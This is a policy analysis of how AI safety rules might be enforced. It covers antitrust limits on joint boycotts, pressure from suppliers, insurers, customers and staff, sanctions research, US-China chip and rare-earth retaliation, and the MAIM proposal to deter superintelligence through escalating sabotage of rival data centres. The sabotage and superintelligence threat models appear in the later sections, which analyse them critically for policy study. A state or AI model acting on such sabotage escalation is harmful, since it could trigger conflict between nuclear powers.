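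A safety motive isn't a sufficient defence under US antitrust law. In 1978 a society of engineers argued before the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from badly built structures. The Court ruled that a group can't justify a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. The argument for slowing AI down is close to the one the Court rejected.

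The penalties also make joint punishment more expensive. A company that wins an antitrust suit collects three times its loss. If a boycott costs the target $1 billion and the target has a one-in-three chance of winning in court, the boycotters should expect to pay $1 billion in damages. Their fine-to-cost ratio is then at most 1, and legal fees would lower it further. The law therefore discourages companies from punishing together, though one company may still punish alone. It especially discourages agreements in which each company promises to punish if the others do, which could in theory solve the free-rider problem.

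Rivals can still jointly petition the government to act against another company, even if they would profit from the action. They can also develop technical standards together. Under a 1984 law, later extended to standards bodies, those that notify the authorities face only single rather than triple damages if they lose in court. That law wouldn't obviously protect a boycott of a company that ignored the standard. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave developers more room for joint safety work than the public debate suggests.

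Amodei calls some forms of coordination among developers "legally challenging" without government support, and AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, also doubted the companies' sincerity (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Critics outside government share his doubts. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it.

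It is reasonable to suspect a leading company's motives when it proposes restraint, since a leader gains from a rule that freezes everyone's position. But a company that was behind would have much less to give up by proposing restraint, so being ahead doesn't show that the proposal is insincere.

Developers that work together on safety already face legal risk. Yildirim (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* that OpenAI disclosed in mid-September that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. Within a week, a lawsuit claimed that all three companies and SpaceXAI had illegally agreed to slow development, possibly harming paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still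 asking contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether existing law is enough. An American exemption wouldn't remove the risk in Europe, where the companies have nobody to ask for one, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*.

An exemption that let developers slow down together also wouldn't automatically let them punish a company that refused. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposes shared standards under which developers must show that their safeguards work before they pass agreed capability thresholds. It doesn't set the first threshold, and *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that an agreement would still have to name who can require a pause. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* warns that it will be difficult to get every frontier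 developer to agree even to the standards.

### Suppliers, insurers, investors and customers

Companies that don't compete with the offender can each act alone, which avoids most of the boycott problem. The table gives rough estimates for a sanction on one leading developer and includes rivals and staff for comparison.

| Who acts | What it costs them | What the developer loses | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
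| A rival withdraws its model | One customer's fees | Convenience, and a model to test against | Its own models and other rivals' |
| A cloud or chip supplier stops selling | Little if other buyers are waiting, otherwise billions of dollars | Months of training, and part of its service to customers | Other suppliers, but slowly |
| An insurer withdraws cover | The premium | Cover worth perhaps hundreds of millions | Its own money |
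| An investor sells | Any fall in the price before it sells | Somewhat cheaper access to capital | Other investors |
| Customers leave | The trouble of switching | Revenue, in proportion to how many leave | New customers |
| Staff resign | Pay and unvested shares | Expertise, a lot of it only if many leave | Recruits and, increasingly, AI |

Computing power is the strongest of these levers, and cloud companies have used it against other kinds of customer. In January 2021 Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler because it wasn't removing violent posts, and Parler was offline for about five weeks. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled services that an Israeli military intelligence unit had used, in breach of Microsoft's terms, to store surveillance data on Palestinians. The Guardian reported that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon, so a customer cut off by one supplier may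 simply switch to another, even when the sanction is justified.

A leading AI developer would be much harder to replace as a customer than Parler, and its suppliers often own part of it. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft's stake of about 27% was worth about $135 billion. If cutting off OpenAI lowered its value by a tenth, Microsoft would lose $13.5 billion on its shares alone. Amazon and Google both supply computing power to Anthropic and own stakes in it. Google could hurt Anthropic badly, but because the two companies also compete, outsiders would probably doubt that Google was acting for safety.

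Owning shares in several developers could have the opposite effect. Suppose a reckless release gains one developer $10 billion and costs another $15 billion in lost trust. Someone who owns only the first developer benefits, while an investor with a tenth of each loses $500 million overall and has a reason to object. Microsoft and Nvidia have each invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, but they also profit when developers buy more computing power.

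Insurers have less leverage, because they can hardly discipline a company that can do without their cover. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of the paper's sources put the figure much lower. It also reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic were considering paying legal claims with investors' money.

Insurance became part of a working system of peer pressure among American nuclear operators. After the accident at Three Mile Island, they founded an institute that inspects every plant, partly with staff borrowed from other operators, and grades it. Chief executives hear one another's grades at a private annual meeting, and the industry's mutual insurer uses the grades when setting premiums. When the institute lost patience with the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where operators had slept on duty,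 it complained to the owner's board, and the chief executive left in early 1988. But the government regulator had already shut the plant down. Most operators also had regional monopolies, so they gained no customers by criticising each other.

Individual customers can easily punish a developer by deleting its app. At the end of February 2026, just as the government was cutting off Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. The number of Americans deleting the ChatGPT app nearly quadrupled in a day, according to the analytics company Sensor Tower, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's app chart. OpenAI amended the agreement within days to restrict domestic surveillance more explicitly. Its own employees had also objected, so customer pressure wasn't the only reason for the change. Customers were also reacting to a very public quarrel, and it would be much harder to start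 a boycott over a skipped safety test.

### Staff who leave

Employees know more than rivals or customers about what a developer is doing, and they can take their skills elsewhere. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk that month. It also reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, thinks current models pose little danger but puts the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, so his view rebuts Coxon's warning at most in part.

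By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left too, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks* relays a later, more concrete claim that OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models while it worked on making them safer and more secure, and that this somewhat weakened its competitive position. It is unclear whether the departures were connected to the pause.

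On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, went further in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). His proposal is odd as a sanction because it applies to all the frontier companies. A developer that keeps a safety rule would lose its cautious staff along with one that breaks it, so neither gains by behaving better. The case for leaving therefore has to rest on slowing the whole industry or alerting the public. Leaving also weakens opposition inside a company, because if the most worried tenth of a safety team resigns, the company loses much more than a tenth of the people who would have objected to a dangerous release.

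A threat to leave can work better than leaving. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter saying they might go to Microsoft unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, whom it had just dismissed. Altman was back within five days, and hardly anyone had to resign. The employees weren't trying to enforce a safety rule, and their threat carried unusually little risk because Microsoft had offered them all jobs. But each of them could sign knowing that hundreds of others had, and the company couldn't have replaced them.

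Walkouts by researchers may soon hurt a developer less, as its models become able to do more of the research. Amodei says that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it is increasingly able to build its own successors.

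## Whether sanctions on a developer would escalate

People who were punished in the laboratory sometimes punished someone in return, and a sanctioned developer or its government could do the same. The target could instead comply with the demand or find a substitute for what it lost. Escalation is a sequence in which each sanction provokes an equal or harsher reply, so a single act of retaliation doesn't establish it.

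Each outcome calls for different evidence. A target has complied if it does what the other side demanded and wouldn't have done so anyway. xAI roughly met this test when it restricted Grok after two countries had blocked the chatbot, though other governments were also pressing the company. A target has adapted if its conduct stays the same, it spends more on substitutes, and its loss shrinks. It has retaliated if it imposes a loss it would not otherwise have imposed. Retaliation is hard to establish because the motive may be unclear. A government that tells its companies to stop buying American chips may be retaliating, protecting its own chipmakers, or both.

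Targets often combine these responses. After the United States and the European Union sanctioned Russia over Ukraine in 2014, Russia banned most food imports from them and kept Crimea. It also built its own payment-card network, so domestic cards still worked when Visa and Mastercard pulled out in 2022.

### What economic sanctions achieve

The best-known study of economic sanctions is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott, joined by Barbara Oegg for the 2007 edition. It covers 204 cases from the First World War to 2000 and counts 34% of them as successes. Each case gets two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the sender (the country imposing the sanction) got what it wanted and one for how much the sanction contributed. A case is a success if the two scores multiply to at least 9, which requires at least a partial result (3) and a substantial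 contribution from the sanction (3). A complete victory (4) to which the sanction contributed little (2) therefore doesn't count.

Success depended on the size of the demand. Sanctions succeeded 51% of the time when senders wanted a modest change of policy, but only 21% when they wanted to stop a military adventure. Repeating a safety test is a fairly modest thing to ask of a developer, but asking a great power to shut down its leading AI programme is at least as ambitious as asking it to call off an invasion.

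In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), the political scientist Robert Pape re-examined the 40 successes among the 115 cases in the dataset's previous edition and accepted only five, which cuts the success rate from 35% to about 4%. He concluded that force had settled 18 of the others, the target had never conceded in eight, six were trade disputes rather than sanctions, and three were unclear. Elliott replied that Pape was asking whether sanctions can replace force, whereas the dataset measures whether they help, sometimes alongside force. Pape's question is more relevant to AI, because a safety rule that needs military backing is much more dangerous to enforce.

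Both counts mostly miss cases in which the target gave in to the threat of sanctions. Suppose a government threatens 100 developers and 60 give in at once. The government sanctions the other 40, and ten of them give in. The success rate is 25% if we count only imposed sanctions and 70% if we also count threats. Researchers therefore built the Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) dataset, which has 1,412 cases from 1945 to 2005 and includes threats that senders never carried out. In *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, Daniel Drezner (2003) found that targets made larger concessions when the dispute ended at the threat stage.

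The Global Sanctions Data Base is larger still, with 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023. Its creators put the success rate at 30 to 50%, according to EXEL Magazine. But they rely largely on governments' own statements to judge success, and a government that wants to lift a sanction has a reason to say it worked. Sanctions that don't work can also last for decades. About one in twenty of those that began in the 1950s is still in place.

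Researchers have studied retaliation much less than compliance, and there is no settled estimate of how often targets retaliate. Targets are more likely to impose sanctions in return if they are wealthier, less democratic or more dependent on trade with the sender. Trade gives a target something to withhold, though depending on it might also make the target cautious. China has a very large economy, an undemocratic government and heavy trade with the United States, so the average rate across all targets would probably understate the chance that China retaliates.

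Senders also avoid difficult targets. In *Sanctions and Alternate Markets*, Peksen and Peterson (2016) studied American sanctions from 1950 to 2005 and found that the United States was less likely to sanction countries whose allies could replace the lost trade. Countries that couldn't easily adapt are therefore overrepresented in the historical record, and its success rates probably overstate how well sanctions would work against a country like China.

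Rivals have a further reason to resist sanctions. *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* presents a simple model in which both sides consider future disputes. When they expect many, the sender imposes sanctions more readily, even at a high cost to itself, but the target concedes less, because giving in now would weaken its position in the next dispute. On this account, Washington and Beijing are likely to sanction each other often and win few concessions.

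### Chips and rare earths

The dispute over AI chips shows how one great power responds when another restricts its developers. The American controls don't target unsafe conduct, but China's responses still indicate what it could do if one of its companies were sanctioned for breaking a safety rule.

| American or allied step | Chinese reply |
|---|---|
| October 2022: controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools | December 2022: complaint to the World Trade Organization. May 2023: partial ban on the American memory maker Micron |
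| June 2023: the Netherlands restricts chipmaking machines | Three days later: export licences for gallium and germanium, which chipmakers use |
| October 2023: tighter limits on AI chips | Three days later: export licences for graphite |
| December 2024: 140 more organisations on the Entity List, and controls on fast memory | Next day: ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
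| April 2025: steep tariffs on Chinese goods | Two days later: export licences for seven rare earths |
| September 2025: Entity List extended to subsidiaries at least half owned by listed companies | Ten days later: controls on five more rare earths and on some foreign goods containing Chinese ones |

The replies became faster and broader. The first, a legal complaint, came two months after the offence, while the ban on gallium came within a day. The licences of April 2025 were mainly a response to tariffs, but they did more damage than any earlier reply. Ford stopped production at a Chicago plant for a week that May because it couldn't get enough rare-earth magnets.

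The list probably isn't complete. According to *Just Do It* (2024), China rarely threatens sanctions before imposing them and often doesn't announce them, partly so that it can deny them. An American company that loses a Chinese contract or waits months for a permit may not know whether it is being punished.

The controls of October 2025 went furthest. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) explains that China claimed control, for the first time, over products that companies in other countries make with Chinese rare earths. China was copying a sanction it had suffered, since the United States had long done the same with semiconductors. President Trump threatened an extra tariff of 100%. He and Xi Jinping met in South Korea on 30 October and agreed to de-escalate. In November the United States suspended its rule on subsidiaries and China suspended its October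 controls, both for a year. China also suspended the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 November 2026.

On 9 November 2026, a day before the first suspension of its rare earth controls ran out, China extended it for two months, which preserved part of the two presidents' deal, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). As the deadline approached, AlterNet's *Trump races to stop November 10 time bomb* (2026) had warned that the controls would return automatically and could halt production of everything from smartphones to fighter jets. Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026) reports that China was still negotiating a broader trade deal with Washington. Fitzgerald's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026) reports that the two governments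 formalised the longer truce ahead of another expected meeting between Trump and Xi. Later that month, China also extended its other suspension until 27 January 2027, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026).

Until October 2025 the sequence looks like escalation. The year since then looks more like bargaining, with each side using sanctions as something to trade. In most of its replies China chose licences over outright bans, which let it tighten or loosen supply without announcing a new policy. Both governments also withdrew their latest steps at the same time, and neither let the truce lapse. But the American chip controls of 2022 are still in force in some form, and so are the Chinese licences of April 2025. Global Rift notes that the suspension never covered those licences. If the truce fails, the next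 round will therefore start with more restrictions in place than the first one did.

Both sides have been adapting. China has invested in its own AI chips and in 2025 discouraged its companies from buying the H20 chips that Washington had just agreed to release. In July 2025 the Pentagon became the largest shareholder in MP Materials, an American rare-earth miner, and guaranteed it a minimum price. Japan took similar steps after China held back rare earths during a dispute in 2010, and cut its dependence on Chinese supplies from about 90% to about 60%. Using a choke point gives the target a reason to find alternatives, so the same sanction usually does less damage the second time.

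China might not react so strongly to a sanction on one company. When the United States put Zhipu on the Entity List, China imposed nothing on the scale of its mineral bans. Its largest responses followed tariffs and rules that affected hundreds or thousands of companies. This is weak evidence, because Zhipu wasn't China's most important developer and there are very few such cases. A sanction that visibly threatened China's place in AI might provoke the larger response. If it contributed to a crisis over Taiwan, the response might be military. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race makes such a crisis more likely to end in war.

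### The threat of sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed a much harsher sanction in *Superintelligence Strategy*. The paper is about superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly every mental task. A country whose rival is about to build it has reason to fear that the rival will keep control and become impossible to resist, or lose control and endanger everyone. The three men expect that country to sabotage the project before it succeeds. If every great power expects sabotage, none has much reason to race. The three men call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

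The attacks would start small and grow harsher if the rival carried on:

1. Spies watch the rival's AI projects.
2. Covert sabotage degrades its training runs.
3. Open cyberattacks disable data centres or their power supply.
4. Physical attacks destroy data centres.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. But a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, while a country following MAIM would act first, to stop a project from being finished. Critics including Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, compare MAIM unfavourably with nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the comparison is misleading, because sabotage can deter a country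 that never finds out who would carry it out.

They argue that the threat is believable because AI projects are easy to damage. The largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to hide underground easily, most AI companies have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. They also recommend talks about which projects would provoke an attack, inspections of data centres, and restraint in fortifying them. In their view, countries will be tempted to attack one another's projects whether or not anyone adopts MAIM, and these measures would make the temptation less dangerous.

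Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the argument into steps and puts a rough probability on each, taking China as the country that feels threatened:

- There is a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence.
- If so, there is a 60% chance that it would attack American AI projects and delay them by at least six months.
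- If it did, there is a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war.

Multiplying the three estimates gives a 25% chance that MAIM works as described. They also imply a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States doesn't back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4), which would mean a conflict between nuclear powers. These are one analyst's guesses, but anyone who accepts them has to regard that outcome as two-thirds as likely as success.

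### Visibility, red lines and early strikes

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that progress towards superintelligence is harder to observe than MAIM requires. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that even developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do. A foreign government has to judge this from outside. MIRI also thinks MAIM is circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade a rival to accept inspections, but without inspections nobody knows when to carry out the threat.

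The main red line that Hendrycks and his co-authors propose is fully automated AI research, in which a large number of AI systems design their successors without people. MIRI objects that this line leaves very little time to respond, and that a country could approach it in steps too small to justify an attack. For example, AI might do 70% of the research one year, 80% the next and 90% the year after, bringing the country steadily closer to full automation without reaching it.

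Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give a rival months or years between the start of automated research and superintelligence. They also argue that a line needn't be precise. No country has knocked out the American power grid with a cyberattack, although the United States has never said exactly which attacks would bring a nuclear response. Delaney similarly notes that nobody has specified what a Russian drone must do before a NATO country shoots it down, but that Russia would probably be bolder if it knew there would be no response.

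Vague red lines work better for attacks on a power grid than for AI projects, because everyone notices a blackout. A vague rule about hidden research leaves each side guessing what the rule is and whether the other has broken it. Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND sees this as the most dangerous feature of the plan. His *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* repeats a warning from an earlier RAND essay that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". A country that reaches superintelligence before its rival strikes might be able to block the strike. The rival therefore can't wait for good evidence, and the better its target's prospects look, the earlier it has to act.

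A formal model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows why the fear of disaster doesn't calm an AI race as it calms a nuclear stand-off. In the nuclear case, a country gains by striking first only if the prize exceeds

(*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π

where *I* is the cost of striking, π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons, and *D* is the damage if it doesn't. If *I* is 1, *D* is 100 and π is 0.9, the prize has to exceed about 12. If the enemy's weapons are well protected and π is only 0.1, it has to exceed 910. Multiplying *D* by ten raises the first figure to about 112, so the more terrible the war, the less attractive the first strike.

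In the model's AI race, the size of the disaster, *D*, has no effect on how large a prize a country needs before it deploys its own system. Waiting doesn't make a disaster any less likely, because the country's rival can cause one anyway. MAIM is meant to restore deterrence by making a bid for superintelligence likely to fail, but it can do so only if sabotage works.

### Whether sabotage would stop a project

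MIRI doubts that sabotage would do more than slow a project down. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI developers can restore a saved copy of a model after an attack on its training, and they run different kinds of hardware in many places. In simulations of a crisis between the United States and China, players often sabotaged each other's projects, but both sides kept advancing more slowly. Mazarr adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without nuclear weapons.

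Hendrycks and Khoja say that delay is useful even if the target never gives up. The target must spend money protecting itself, it learns which methods alarm its rivals most, and it reveals its intentions if it carries on. This is a reasonable case for using sabotage to slow a race, but it is weaker than the claim that no country would dare to attempt a monopoly.

An attack can also lead the target to adapt. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq started a larger nuclear programme in secret. A country that lost a data centre could likewise build smaller ones, bury them or spread its training over many sites, and its rivals would know less about its progress. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects become resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, missile strikes will be the only threat left. The escalation ladder would then lose its lower steps, which are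 meant to give both sides time to stop.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that a threat is stable only if each side can see and sabotage the other's projects. Delaney notes that supporters of MAIM might therefore want AI companies to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, and to build data centres in remote places where an attack would kill fewer people. But a foreign government that can sabotage a company can also steal from it, and criminals may be able to get in too.

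Mazarr prefers the opposite course, in which the two countries would promise not to attack each other's AI projects and would disperse and fortify their data centres so that an attack wouldn't be worthwhile. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment at which one country gains absolute power. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience over attempts to restrict progress. If Mazarr is right about the pace, his plan is clearly safer. But if one country can pull far ahead within months, fortified data centres protect the country that is breaking the rule, and its rivals have only its promises to rely on.

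Such promises are hard to make believable. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a leading country that tries to signal that it won't abuse its advantage. Its rival sees the signal and decides whether to start a war before the leader gains that advantage. But the promise matters most after the leader has become too strong for anyone to enforce it. Delaney suggests that a country could train its AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, but doubts that the United States would restrict itself that much.

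### Enforcement in a draft treaty

MIRI itself proposes moving the red line to something outsiders can count. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a complete draft treaty. It prohibits any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations, somewhat less than DeepSeek's R1 needed. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, has to be in a monitored facility. These limits are very strict, but an inspector can check them without judging how clever a model is.

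A dispute under the treaty would go through these steps:

1. A country that suspects a violation notifies the other, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself.
2. If this doesn't settle the matter, an executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, can order an inspection. The suspected country has to admit the inspectors within 24 hours.
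3. If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the country give up chips, or call for sanctions.
4. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence of a forbidden project can take "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks and the seizure of chips to military strikes.

The draft limits the use of force. An attack must be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker must publicly state which activity it is targeting and what would make it stop. The attack must stop once the coalition certifies that the activity has ended, or once the target has verifiably given up or destroyed the chips. The attacker may not annex territory or change the government. The other members promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews each attack afterwards.

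The promise not to retaliate is the treaty's most direct attempt to prevent escalation, but it is weakest in the cases that matter most. It doesn't bind countries that never joined, although the treaty also allows attacks on them. A member that is already breaking the treaty to build superintelligence may well break this promise too.

The inspection rules also have a gap. The council can order an inspection only by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own sites. The other country would then have to either do nothing or act alone on whatever its spies had found, which brings back the poor visibility that the treaty is meant to solve. Scher and colleagues partly address this by giving both countries the right to run their own verification and by offering asylum to whistleblowers.

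A country can't easily escape the treaty's restrictions by leaving. It has to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large groups of chips, and other members may still attack it if it starts a forbidden project. These terms close the route that North Korea took when it left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and then built a bomb, but they may also discourage countries from joining. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options that wouldn't require an attack, such as switches that let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chips, or chips that stop working unless several countries renew their licences.

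All of this depends on reliable monitoring. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that many verification methods are incomplete on their own but could work well together. It also warns that verification will become much harder if developers learn to train strong models with less computation or on widely scattered chips. The draft treaty bans research into both, but such a ban is harder to verify than a limit on chips.

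### Ways to limit a reply

Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, a party that reported a serious violation could bring back the United Nations' sanctions after 30 days unless the Security Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Vetoing that resolution would restore the sanctions, so no country could use its veto to block them. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025. A similar rule in an AI treaty would stop a violator from protecting itself with its veto, but it would also let one member reimpose sanctions based on a false accusation.

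The World Trade Organization limits retaliation between its members. If arbitrators find that one member's illegal subsidy has hurt another, the injured member can impose tariffs up to the value of the harm. In the long dispute over Airbus and Boeing, arbitrators allowed the United States to impose tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods a year and the European Union to impose them on about $4 billion of American goods. The two sides suspended their tariffs in 2021. A cap keeps retaliation from growing with each round, but it requires someone to estimate the harm in money, and nobody has a good way to do that for a skipped safety test or a small increase in the risk of catastrophe.

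Graduated sanctions, like the ones Ostrom found in long-lived commons, take time to escalate, which is a problem if a developer could finish a dangerous project within months. Starting sanctions when a company refuses an inspection, before anyone knows whether it has broken the underlying rule, would leave more time to escalate them.

American export controls already work this way for some Chinese companies. Since October 2022, if a foreign government prevents American officials for 60 days from checking how a company uses controlled goods, the United States can put the company on a list of unverified buyers, which makes it harder for suppliers to ship to it. After another 60 days without a check, the United States can move the company to the much harsher Entity List. That December, it took about 25 Chinese organisations off the list of unverified buyers after China's commerce ministry helped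 arrange the checks. China complied in the same month that it filed its complaint about the chip controls with the World Trade Organization. The demand was small, and each company knew what it had to do to get off the list.
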